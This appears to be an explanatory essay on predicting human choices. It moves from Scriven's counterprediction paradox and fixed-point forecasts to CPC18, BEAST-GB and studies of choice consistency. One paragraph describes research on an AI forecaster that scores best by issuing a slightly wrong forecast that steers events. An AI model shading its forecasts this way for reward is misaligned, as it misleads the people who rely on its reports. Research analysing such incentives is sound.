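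A forecaster can usually avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret. Scriven argued that in some cases secrecy doesn't help, because nobody could work out a correct forecast.

### Scriven's argument

Suppose Nadia has to choose between curry and soup, and the manager wants to predict which she will take. Scriven's argument needs three assumptions about her:

- She can take either dish, has to take one, and chooses rationally.
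- She cares more about surprising the manager than about which dish she gets. If the curry is worth 10 to her and the soup 6, a surprise must be worth more than 4.
- She knows all the information the manager is using, and has time before lunch to work out what it implies about her choice.

Now suppose the manager's information correctly implies that Nadia will take the curry. The manager is rational too, so he predicts curry. Nadia can draw the same conclusion from the same information, so she knows his prediction and takes the soup. This contradicts the assumption that the prediction was correct. The same reasoning rules out a true prediction of soup, so any prediction the information implies is false. True statements never imply a false one, so if everything the manager knows is true, it doesn't imply which dish she will take, however much he knows.

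Nadia can still defy the manager if he expects the trick and reverses his prediction, because she can work out the reversed prediction too. A waiter who watches them both could predict her choice, unless she also wants to surprise the waiter and knows what he knows. In that case she needs a third dish. With ten dishes she can defy nine forecasters at once, because at least one dish will always be one that none of them named.

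Scriven considers the objection to his argument that if we knew everything about a person, she might have to do what we predicted. He answers with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that such a predictor would have made.

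Nadia could also toss a coin, and the manager would then be right half the time. Choosing at random among more options would make her harder to predict. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country can defend only one city and has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defence works 37.5 percent of the time, and with five cities it works 15 percent of the time. But a coin makes Nadia only as unpredictable as the coin itself, while Scriven's conclusion is stronger because it is supposed to hold even if nothing in the world is random.

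### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that Nadia and the manager can both finish their calculations.

The manager has to work out what Nadia will do, which depends on her calculation, and she has to work out what he will predict, which depends on his. Suppose that reproducing someone's calculation takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the manager uses 1,000 steps, Nadia needs at least 1,001, but he would have needed at least 1,002 to allow for hers. They can't both finish, however many steps each has. If he has more, she runs out of steps and falls back on some other way of choosing, which he can predict. He has to guess if she has more, because he runs out before reaching a prediction.

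Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that the manager and the diner could both finish their calculations, and they treat Scriven's strange conclusion as a reason to deny it. They also explain why the premise is easy to miss. For any given manager, some possible diner could calculate enough to defy him, and for any given diner, some possible manager could calculate enough to predict her. It doesn't follow that a manager and a diner can both calculate enough against each other, but the phrase "both can calculate enough" could describe either situation.

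Scriven could instead suppose that Nadia can postpone lunch for as long as she needs. But then the manager could also have unlimited time, and both might calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson say that endless calculation is impossible even in principle.

Their reply seems right, and it leaves a weaker result standing: for every forecaster there could be someone he can't predict.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes commented on Scriven's argument at a 1963 conference and published his remarks as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, cite him to support the point that everything in such a situation is still determined, so it is not essentially unpredictable. Scriven accepted that Nadia's choice has a cause and that we could explain it afterwards. He denied only that anyone could always know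 the effect in advance.

### A machine with two lights

Later versions of the argument avoid the race by making the predictor reveal its prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Whichever colour you feed it as a prediction, it flashes the other. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács adapts a version by the philosopher Richard Holton, in which the predictor must press a coloured button at 11:59 and a bulb lights up at noon.

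The predictor will fail even if it knows every law of physics, the position of every particle and the wiring of the box, and can calculate at any speed, because the box acts after the prediction. If P is the colour of the button and A the colour of the light, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the wiring ensures that A = not-P.

The outcome need not be in doubt. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor has a default answer for when it can't find a prediction that will come true. If the default is red, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the green bulb will light. But the predictor can't enter "green" without making that answer wrong. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks there is nothing more to the puzzle than this, since nobody can predict an outcome while also acting to bring about the opposite.

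Many philosophers still call this a paradox. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix which bulb will light. A predictor that knew both could apparently calculate the colour and press the matching button, but the wiring guarantees that whichever button it presses will be wrong.

### Why a perfect predictor fails

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish embedded predictors, which are part of the world they predict, from external ones, which are not. In a deterministic world, the past fixes both the button P and the light A. A correct embedded prediction also requires P = A, a third condition that these fixed values may not meet. An external predictor's forecast is separate from P, and nothing in the world can react to it, so it can always match A.

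Predictors that are part of the world they predict can still often succeed. An astronomer can predict Jupiter's orbit because her calculations have a negligible effect on it. If we rewired the box to light whichever colour the predictor named, every prediction would come true. On this account, Scriven was wrong to conclude that the information doesn't imply the choice, because the problem may only be that nobody inside the world can announce what it implies and still be right.

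Victor Gijsbers objects that being outside the world is not enough. As Takács explains his argument, an external predictor must also get from the initial conditions to its forecast by some procedure. If a machine inside the world can run the same procedure, it can work out the forecast and do the opposite, without any signal from outside. Gijsbers traces this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop:

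1. Suppose there were such a program, H, which always answers correctly.
2. Write a contrary program that asks H whether the contrary program itself will stop. If H answers yes, it runs forever. If H answers no, it stops.
3. Either answer is wrong, so H can't exist.

The proof shows that we can know a deterministic system completely and still have no method for predicting it. But it concerns whether a program will ever stop, whereas the box has to light a bulb by noon. An outside programmer with a copy of the predictor's program could predict the box by running the program up to 11:59 and reversing its answer. Turing's result explains some cases of unpredictability, but the two-light machine seems too simple to need that explanation. Takács reports that Rummens also dismisses the halting-problem version as an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents.

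Ismael's explanation is that no embedded predictor can have all the information it needs. In Newton's physics, the predictor would need a list of every particle and force, and would also have to know that the list was complete, because anything missing from it might disturb the box. No collection of observations could establish that the list was complete. In Einstein's special relativity, influences travel no faster than light. Something 10 million kilometres away at 11:59 could affect the box by noon, but no news of it could have reached the predictor when it pressed the button.

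Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the predictor could guess the complete state of the world instead of knowing it. If the guess were right and the predictor calculated correctly from it, the box would still defy the prediction. The same objection applies to explanations based on imprecise measurements or on laws too hard to compute, since a predictor could guess what it can't measure or compute.

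Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. On this view, laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens, including the prediction and the light, rather than making things happen. Dorst compares the predictor to someone who must guess which melody a pianist is playing, but can answer only by playing a note on the same piano. If the notes are rigged, every guess changes the melody into a different one. Similarly, any guess about the laws that leads to a prediction for the box helps make different laws true.

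Dorst accepts that this solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin argue that no explanation is necessary, because a perfect predictor and a working box that defies it cannot both exist without contradiction. Dorst concedes that we may not need an explanation but thinks we should prefer to have one, as mathematicians prefer proofs that show why a theorem is true.

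For anyone interested in forecasting, the contradiction seems to be enough of an explanation. If a predictor did guess the laws and the state of the world correctly, either its prediction would never reach the box or the box would break. These philosophers disagree about the nature of laws, but they all expect a working box to light the bulb that was not predicted.

### Forecasts that survive publication

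A forecast that everyone has read can still come true if the forecaster has allowed for their reaction to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, used a mathematical theorem to show that this is sometimes possible.

Suppose a town is voting on a new swimming pool, and a polling firm publishes a forecast p of the share who will vote yes. The more comfortable the expected win, the fewer supporters turn out, so the actual share is

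f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

If the firm publishes 70 percent, the result is 42 percent. If it publishes 42 percent instead, the result is 53.2 percent, and a forecast of 53.2 percent produces 48.7 percent. Each correction leaves an error 0.4 times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction. To find the forecast p that comes true, we set p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives 1.4p = 0.7 and so p = 0.5. If the firm publishes 50 percent, half the voters vote yes.

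A number that a rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

At least one forecast will match the result even after it is published if the public reacts continuously, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent. The result minus the forecast is therefore at least zero when the forecast is 0 percent and at most zero when it is 100 percent. Because this difference changes continuously, it must be exactly zero for some forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

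The theorem doesn't give the firm a way to find the right forecast. If a forecast of p led to a result of 1 − p, a firm that started at 70 percent and kept changing its forecast to match the last result would alternate between 70 and 30 forever, although a forecast of 50 would have come true. To do better, the firm needs to know how voters react. Repeated forecasting sometimes helps. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster describe a game in which players repeatedly respond to a public forecast of how they will play. The forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

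Several different forecasts may also each come true if published. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that a forecast share of p produces a result of 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent would all be correct, while a forecast of 60 percent would produce about 65. The firm would decide the election by choosing which correct forecast to publish. Ismael gives an extreme case, in which someone asks a predictor what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be true, so the facts do not limit what it can display.

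A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may prefer a forecast that is slightly wrong. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss an AI forecaster whose predictions can influence events, and whose reward would be highest for honest forecasts if its predictions had no influence. For example, suppose an event has probability 0.3 + 0.2p when the forecast is p, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of its error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.375 would match the actual probability. But the average penalty is lowest when the forecast is one third and the actual probability is about 0.367, because a lower forecast makes the event less likely and so easier to predict.

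*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of the theorem. One difficulty is that voters come in whole numbers, so their reactions can't be continuous. Suppose the town has 101 voters and we round the formula's result to the nearest vote. A forecast of 50 yes votes then produces 51, and a forecast of 51 produces 50, so no exact forecast comes true. An error of one vote hardly matters unless the vote is this close and the firm has to name the winner.

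Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Reactions that jump

Scriven's own reply to Simon was that voters may react abruptly at 50 percent, because that is where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a candidate, but 5 percent of all voters will desert her if she is forecast to win. She will get 47 percent of the vote if the forecast is above 50 percent, and 52 percent otherwise. No forecast comes true, and each one predicts the wrong winner or a tie that doesn't happen. If only 1 percent deserted her, a forecast of 51 percent would be correct.

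The two-light machine reacts just as abruptly. It accepts only two forecasts, red and green, and lights whichever one wasn't forecast, so neither is a fixed point. Letting it accept probabilities doesn't create a fixed point if it lights red whenever the forecast chance of green is at least one half, and green otherwise. The actual chance of green is then always 0 or 1, and it jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half, where the fixed point would have been.

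A less extreme contrarian is predictable in a limited sense. Suppose that when Nadia hears that she will take the curry with probability p, she takes it with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 90 percent lowers her probability to 10 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent is accurate, because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The manager can publish that forecast every day and be right about how often she eats curry, but it doesn't help him guess what she will eat today.

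Scriven claimed that a counterpredictive person could defy statistical forecasts as easily as any others, by doing something 100 − r percent of the time when the forecast is r percent. He overlooked the case where r is 50, in which she would do exactly what was forecast. She could respond to a forecast of 50 percent by doing it 80 percent of the time instead, but if her response varies continuously with the forecast, some other forecast will come true. She can defy every probability forecast only if her response jumps at some point.

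Real people and machines may find it hard to change their behaviour abruptly at an exact threshold. If the box reads the forecast with a small random error, its chance of lighting green falls steeply but smoothly as the forecast rises past one half, and some forecast in that range equals the true chance of green.

### Sealed predictions

The manager can avoid most of these problems by writing his prediction down, sealing it in an envelope and opening it after lunch. Neither Nadia nor the box can react to a prediction that is hidden from them. Scriven's argument also covers secret predictions, but only if Nadia can reconstruct them, and an ordinary diner doesn't know what the manager knows about her.

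A forecast is harder to keep secret if the forecaster acts on it. If the manager cooks no soup because he expects Nadia to have curry, she can see what he expects. Scriven therefore advises anyone with secret knowledge of an opponent to save it for when a lot is at stake.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Ismael notes that forecasters can practically ignore their own influence when they predict tides or the winner of an Oscar, but not when they publish election forecasts or trade on the stock market. People who learn of a forecast will also defy it only if they want to. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a man who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour mend a shed, sees no reason not to, and helps. They add that defying predictions is not in itself a sign of free will, since a simple machine can be made to do the opposite of what is predicted.

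Predicting oneself is a special case because the prediction can't be kept from the person it is about. Takács, building on Donald MacKay's work, imagines a man named Peter whose computer scans his brain and displays what he will decide. Reading the screen changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer hold, and a new prediction that allowed for this change would change his brain again when he read it. Takács concludes that Peter can never be certain of his own future decisions. But a change in his brain need not change his decision. If the screen shows that he will have coffee, and he likes coffee, he may well have one.

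## Experiments that predict choices between gambles and in games

Participants in most laboratory experiments never see the forecasts of their choices, so they can't deliberately prove the forecasts wrong. Researchers often have them choose between gambles, because a few numbers describe each problem completely and it is easy to generate thousands more.

A fair test also requires that the forecaster hasn't seen the answers. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes CPC18, an open competition designed to meet this requirement. The organisers gave every team the results for 210 choice problems and published another 60 problems only after the deadline. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model.

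Each problem offered two gambles, A and B, and participants chose between them 25 times. After the first five choices, they also saw what both gambles had paid each time. In some problems, they weren't told the probabilities of one of the gambles. The 926 participants, mostly students in Israel, each faced 30 problems, for a total of 694,500 choices. The teams had to predict how often people would choose each gamble.

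### How BEAST works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give some probabilities too much weight and others too little.

BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools", has a different starting point. It assumes that people roughly estimate what each gamble pays on average, and also imagine a few of the ways it might turn out. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets out the rule. For each problem, BEAST simulates 4,000 people, and each of them picks gamble A when

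(E_A − E_B) + (S_A − S_B) + noise > 0.

Here E is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and S is the average of the few payoffs she imagines. The simulated people differ in how many payoffs they imagine, how noisy their judgement is, and which of four methods they tend to use:

- imagining outcomes with their real probabilities
- treating all the outcomes as equally likely
- considering only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss
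- expecting the worst.

Suppose A pays nothing for certain, while B wins $1 with a 90 percent chance and otherwise loses $10. On average B loses ten cents, so the first bracket is 0.1. A simulated person who imagines two outcomes of B, drawn with their real probabilities, has an 81 percent chance of imagining two wins. If both are wins, the second bracket is −1 and the total is −0.9, so she takes B unless the noise is large. Someone who expects the worst imagines losing $10 and takes A. BEAST's forecast is the share of the 4,000 simulated people who take each gamble.

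People who imagine only a few outcomes will often miss a rare one, so BEAST tends to predict that they choose the gamble that usually gives the better outcome. This idea comes from research on how people and animals learn from experience. Prospect theory was designed to explain choices by people who understand and believe the stated probabilities. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* argues that a field can keep the same assumptions for decades even when other assumptions would predict better, and cites an earlier competition, in 2015, as evidence that open contests help.

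### Giving the theory to a learning algorithm

The winning entry in CPC18 combined BEAST with machine learning. Its algorithm received 31 inputs for each problem. Fourteen described the problem itself, and four were simple comparisons, such as the difference in average payoff. Twelve were based on ideas behind BEAST, such as how much more often option A beats option B than the reverse. The last input was BEAST's forecast.

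The algorithm, called gradient boosting, builds small decision trees one at a time. Each tree sorts the problems into groups using a few yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then corrects the forecasts for each group. For example, if the forecasts so far are too high for problems with hidden probabilities and possible losses, the next tree can lower them. The winner used 978 trees, none more than three questions deep.

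Most of these corrections were small, since the final forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. But the predictions got worse when Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's forecast or the inputs based on its ideas.

### How many people a forecast is worth

The competition scored models by mean squared error, which is hard to interpret. Plonsky and colleagues therefore convert it into an "equivalent number of observations". This is the number of people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

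Suppose the population is evenly divided between A and B. If we count A as 1 and B as 0, a single choice has a variance of 0.25, so the average of a random sample of n people has a mean squared error of 0.25/n as an estimate of the true share choosing A. A model that is off by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.01. These errors are equal when n is 25, so the model predicts the share as accurately as a sample of 25 people.

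| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting with BEAST | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best purely behavioural model, a variant of BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The one entry without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The gap between the first two is too small to show that machine learning improves on a good theory, and 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner. The entry without any theory did significantly worse. One entry is weak evidence about how well such models can do, but almost every team evidently thought 210 problems were too few to learn from without a theory.

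After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on the gambles with known probabilities, using only the choices people made before they saw any results. BEAST was worth 15.2 people and prospect theory 7.2. The fitted version of prospect theory treats a 1 percent chance of a prize roughly like a 1.7 percent chance, and a 50 percent chance like a 45 percent chance. It also uses the logit rule, without which prospect theory predicts that everyone will make the same choice. The version without the rule was worth slightly less than one person, meaning that one stranger's choices would have been a slightly better guide.

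### The completeness ratio

The equivalent number of observations doesn't measure how much better a model could get. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes two reasons why a model of choices between gambles might make mistakes. The model may use the description of the gamble badly, in which case a better formula would help, or the description may contain too little information for any formula to predict the choice.

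Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed the completeness ratio to separate the two:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best possible error).

The baseline is a crude rule, such as guessing at random. If the baseline's error is 100, the model's error is 68, and the lowest possible error is 60, then the model's completeness is (100 − 68)/(100 − 60), or 80 percent. The model has achieved most of the possible improvement, even though 68 percent of the baseline error remains.

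The ratio depends heavily on what we compare the model with. A worse baseline, with an error of 200, would raise the same model's completeness to 94 percent. With the original baseline, if knowing people's ages lowered the best possible error from 60 to 40, the model's completeness would fall to 53 percent, though its predictions would be the same.

If many people have faced each problem, we can estimate the lowest possible prediction error by predicting the average answer to each one. Otherwise, researchers often use the error of a flexible machine-learning algorithm, which may be noticeably higher than the lowest possible.

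Liang lists several settings in which economic models are nearly complete. One is predicting the certainty equivalent of a gamble with two or three possible prizes, which is the certain sum that people consider as good as the gamble. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Plonsky and colleagues give a completeness of 93.8 percent for a version of prospect theory. They used data from 15 experiments that He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled to compare 53 existing models. These gambles had at most two outcomes each, and participants did not see the results.

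BEAST, without refitting, had a completeness of 88.9 percent in CPC18 but only 36 percent in these 15 experiments. BEAST gives a lot of weight to average payoffs, but participants in many of these experiments largely ignored them. A theory's completeness in one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to its completeness in another.

Fitting a theory's parameters to the data also raises these ratios. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, examines how well theories would predict with parameter values that earlier studies found plausible. For certainty equivalents, expected utility kept 85 percent of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, and prospect theory kept 66 percent. For example, if both theories had a completeness of 90 percent when fitted, they would have about 77 and 59 percent without fitting. Disappointment aversion, a theory that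 gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3 percent of its fitted completeness.

### New people and new experiments

In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning method BEAST-GB and test it on two larger datasets. It predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. According to the 2024 revision, its completeness was above 92 percent in CPC18 and in both larger datasets, one of which was Choices13k, the largest public collection of risky choices. With that much data, removing BEAST's own forecast hardly affected the algorithm's accuracy, but removing the inputs based on BEAST's ideas still reduced it.

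BEAST-GB reached 94.8 percent even in the 15 experiments where BEAST alone did badly. In those experiments, BEAST often mispredicted how many people would choose a gamble, but it mostly ranked the problems correctly by how many people chose it. An algorithm can correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low as long as their order is roughly right.

A harder test is to predict choices in an experiment run by different researchers with different participants. Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the 15 experiments and predicted choices in the remaining one, repeating this for each experiment. Its average completeness was 85.3 percent.

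Some of the problems had appeared in more than one experiment, so one could also predict people's choices in the new experiment from what others had chosen in the same problem elsewhere. BEAST-GB's squared error was 10 percent lower than the error of those predictions, and none of the 53 behavioural models did as well. BEAST-GB could be more accurate because each experiment had a limited number of participants, so their average choice was partly a matter of chance. A model that learns from many problems can smooth out some of this variation.

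### Games against other people

Predicting choices in games is more complicated, because a player's best choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. Each game had two players with two options each. The players were recruited online and didn't learn the result of one game before playing the next.

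Here is a game of this kind, in which Nadia picks A or B and a stranger picks C or D at the same time:

| | Stranger picks C | Stranger picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia picks A | Nadia 40, stranger 10 | Nadia 10, stranger 30 |
| Nadia picks B | Nadia 20, stranger 10 | Nadia 20, stranger 30 |

The stranger does better with D whatever Nadia does, so Nadia should expect D and pick B. This pair of choices, B and D, is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But if Nadia ignores the stranger's payoffs and treats C and D as equally likely, A is worth 25 on average and B 20, so she picks A. Economists call this level-1 thinking. A level-2 thinker assumes that the stranger is a level-1 thinker, and so picks B.

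Zhu and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that Nash equilibrium had a completeness of 24 percent, while a model that combined level-1 thinking with random error and a dislike of risk reached 82 percent. The random error follows the logit rule, so with β at 0.2 and a five-point advantage from A, Nadia has a 73 percent chance of picking A.

This model used the same β for every game. Zhu and colleagues then used a neural network to choose a different β for each game, along with the player's level of thinking and how much error she expects from the other player. If a confusing game lowers β to 0.05, for example, Nadia's chance of picking A falls to 56 percent, although the payoffs still favour it by five points. Using the network raised completeness to 97 percent.

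In this study, 100 percent is the accuracy of another neural network, which was trained on the same games and had no built-in theory. So 97 percent means the model captured nearly everything this network had learned, but it doesn't measure how much the network missed.

Zhu and colleagues used the fitted model to work out what makes a game hard. They found that games were harder when they had features such as more steps of reasoning or more difficult trade-offs between the options. The researchers combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with new players. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, and were less sure that they had chosen well. These correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, but they suggest that the varying β reflects real difficulty.

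### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, study 1,000 choices between gambles that a language model described without numbers. About 31 people made each choice.

In one problem, the first option paid 1 for certain, and the second had a 23 percent chance of paying 5 and otherwise paid 2. Anyone who sees these numbers should take the second, because it always pays more. But the descriptions presented the first as consistent and the second as suited to people who enjoy risk, so someone who reads only the descriptions could reasonably choose the first.

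The best predictor was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, after further training on 900 of these problems and some numerical gambles. On the remaining 100 problems, it correctly predicted the option most people chose 88 percent of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.0110, so it was typically off by about 10 percentage points.

Part of that error was unavoidable. If the population is evenly split, the average of 31 people has a mean squared error of 0.25/31, or about 0.008, so even a perfect forecast of the population would have that much error. GPT-4o may have been closer to the best possible error than its score suggests.

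Using BEAST did not help predict choices between options described in words. Marantz and Plonsky had a language model compare the options on features taken from BEAST, then used those comparisons to predict what most people chose. They were right only 73 percent of the time. For gambles described in numbers, BEAST-GB still predicted choices slightly better than GPT-4o. Perhaps the theory doesn't apply to verbal descriptions, or the language model extracted the wrong features from them. The study tried no theory other than BEAST.

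A model can also predict people's choices well but not behave like a person when it makes its own choices. Musslick (2025) argues this about Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments.

### Theories that fit too easily

A theory can achieve high completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure called restrictiveness, which, like the VC dimension, can be used to check for this. To calculate it, a researcher generates many sets of artificial behaviour that meet only minimal conditions, such as never valuing a gamble above its top prize, then fits the theory to each set and measures the error. If the theory fits almost all of them closely, it is not restrictive, and its success with real people is only weak evidence for it.

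The number of parameters in a theory is a poor measure of how many patterns it can fit. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) compares expected utility with "dual theory", in which people value money in proportion to its amount but distort the probabilities. Both theories have two parameters, but in the version of expected utility Cueva uses, both affect how quickly extra money loses its value, so their effects largely overlap. In dual theory, one parameter controls the shape of the distortion and the other its overall height, so the theory can fit many more patterns.

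Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of noisy valuations by people who followed expected utility. Two standard methods that penalise theories for each parameter identified expected utility only 48 percent of the time, because dual theory often fitted the noise better. Testing the theories on held-out data raised this to 68 percent.

He then used a penalty based on how many different datasets each theory could fit well. The penalty was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory. These are on a logarithmic scale, so dual theory had to make the data more than 25 times as probable as expected utility did for the method to select it. When expected utility had generated the data, the method identified it 99 percent of the time, and it did equally well when dual theory had generated the data.

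Einsiedler finds that the formulas of expected utility, prospect theory and disappointment aversion rule out little conceivable behaviour by themselves. Most of the restriction comes from limiting their parameters to the values that researchers usually find. With those values, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion but predicts far better.

Theories of people who don't maximise a single ranking can be even more flexible. Suppose Nadia chooses curry over pizza, pizza over soup, and soup over curry, but takes curry when all three are available. No ranking fits these choices, but at least three other models do:

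- Shortlisting: she rejects soup whenever pizza is available, then picks from what is left, preferring soup to curry and curry to pizza.
- Limited attention: she likes curry best and soup least, but fails to notice the curry when soup is the only alternative.
- Overwhelming choice: this is also a model of attention, but anything she notices on a large menu she must also notice on a smaller one. She might like pizza best, then soup, then curry, but overlook the pizza whenever curry is available and the soup when all three are.

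Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, tested these models on choices among four knitted dresses. The 277 participants, recruited from a social network for knitters, chose once from each of the 11 possible menus. For 195 people, a single strict ranking of the dresses explained every choice. At least one of the three models exactly fitted the choices of 77 of the other 82.

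The models were fitted to every choice each person made, leaving none to predict, so the 94 percent is not a forecasting success rate. The limited attention model fitted 75 of the 82 people, but it also fitted 37 percent of simulated participants who chose at random. In a second experiment, with five ponchos and 16 menus, it fitted all 167 people who did not follow a ranking, but also all the random choosers. The shortlisting model fitted only 4 of the 82 people in the first experiment, but it also fitted only about 1 percent of random choosers, so a fit with shortlisting is more informative than a fit with limited attention.

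Even a model that fits someone's choices exactly may not determine what she likes. When limited attention could explain a person's dress choices, an average of 1,932 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention fitted them. Akgün and Gerasimou narrow these down to about eight by preferring combinations in which the person notices more options, but a forecaster would still have to guess which one is right. Another approach is to keep an ordinary ranking and treat the choices it can't explain as mistakes. Usually one or two mistakes were enough, and only one ranking then fitted.

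### Averages and individuals

Twelve features define a problem in CPC18, and eight payoffs define one of Zhu and colleagues' games. In both, the experimenter supplies all the options. Someone deciding whether to change careers has to think of the options herself, and usually can't list what might happen or how likely it is. The success of these models is good evidence that people's responses to small, well-defined problems are regular, but much weaker evidence about choices like changing careers.

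Most of these studies predict what share of a group will choose each option, not what each person will choose. If a model correctly predicts that 60 percent of people will choose A, the best guess for any one of them is A, and it will be wrong 40 percent of the time. A theory of the average person can also miss how much people differ. Einsiedler finds that expected utility and disappointment aversion can't reproduce the spread in people's valuations, even when the theories' parameters can vary from person to person.

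CPC18 included a second contest, to predict the choices of 30 particular people. The teams had each person's 625 choices in 25 problems, and had to predict how often that person would choose each gamble in five others. They also knew how at least 90 other people had behaved in each of those five problems. The organisers' simplest baseline predicted that each person would do what the others had done on average. None of the twelve entries beat this baseline, and the winning entry was almost the same as it.

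The contest tested only 30 people on five problems each, so it could easily have missed a small advantage from knowing the individual. But the teams had far more data about each person than most forecasters get, and they did not manage to use it.

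## How far people agree with themselves

If Nadia answers the same question differently on different days, even a perfect model of her tastes could not predict all her answers. Researchers study this by asking people the same question again. A person's self-consistency is how often they give the same answer, and under some assumptions it shows how accurately their choices could be predicted.

### Asking again

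Psychologists expected people's answers to vary long before economists did. In 1927, Louis Leon Thurstone pointed out that someone who compares the same two lights several times will sometimes judge the first brighter and sometimes the second. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee applied this idea to gambling in 1949. They offered ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen the same gambles many times. In each, a player could roll five dice to try to beat a poker hand shown on a card, winning a stated sum if he succeeded and losing five cents if he failed.

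In expected utility theory, a player's preference between accepting and refusing a gamble is fixed. Mosteller and Nogee instead used the variation in players' answers to define indifference, as accepting a gamble half the time. This let them apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. Let winning nothing have utility 0 and losing five cents have utility −1. If a player is indifferent to a gamble with probability p of winning a sum M, then

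p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

For example, if he accepts a one-in-three chance of winning 12 cents half the times it is offered, 12 cents has a utility of 2 for him.

In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme repeated choices between gambles on different days, and many later experiments followed their design.

In experiments where people chose between the same gambles more than once, two answers to the same question differed between a tenth and a quarter of the time. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) analysed the choices of 155 people who saw 47 pairs of gambles four times each, and found that two answers to the same question agreed 80.7 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 questions twelve times each over a week, and agreed with themselves 76.0 percent of the time.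 Earlier experiments with similar gambles had found agreement of 79 percent and, when only successive rounds were compared, 89.8 percent.

One possible explanation is that experimenters usually shuffle the questions, and the previous question can influence how people see the next. Spicer and colleagues tested this by repeating some rounds in the same order, but this didn't change how often people agreed with themselves. People agreed with themselves less when more time had passed, and more as they gained practice. But practice did not make them better at picking the gamble with the higher average payoff. In the first experiment they picked it less often over time, and increasingly chose whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome.

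How consistent people seem depends on what we count. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, asked 103 students to choose four times between each of 37 pairs of gambles. Students gave the same answer all four times in 81 percent of cases, but only three students did so for every pair.

### Varying on purpose

Most theories treat these changes as unintended. In the drift diffusion model, for example, a person keeps a running total of evidence for and against each option, and chooses an option when the total passes that option's threshold. On average the total moves towards the better option, but each new piece of evidence is noisy. If the options are almost equally good, the noise can easily carry the total to the wrong threshold.

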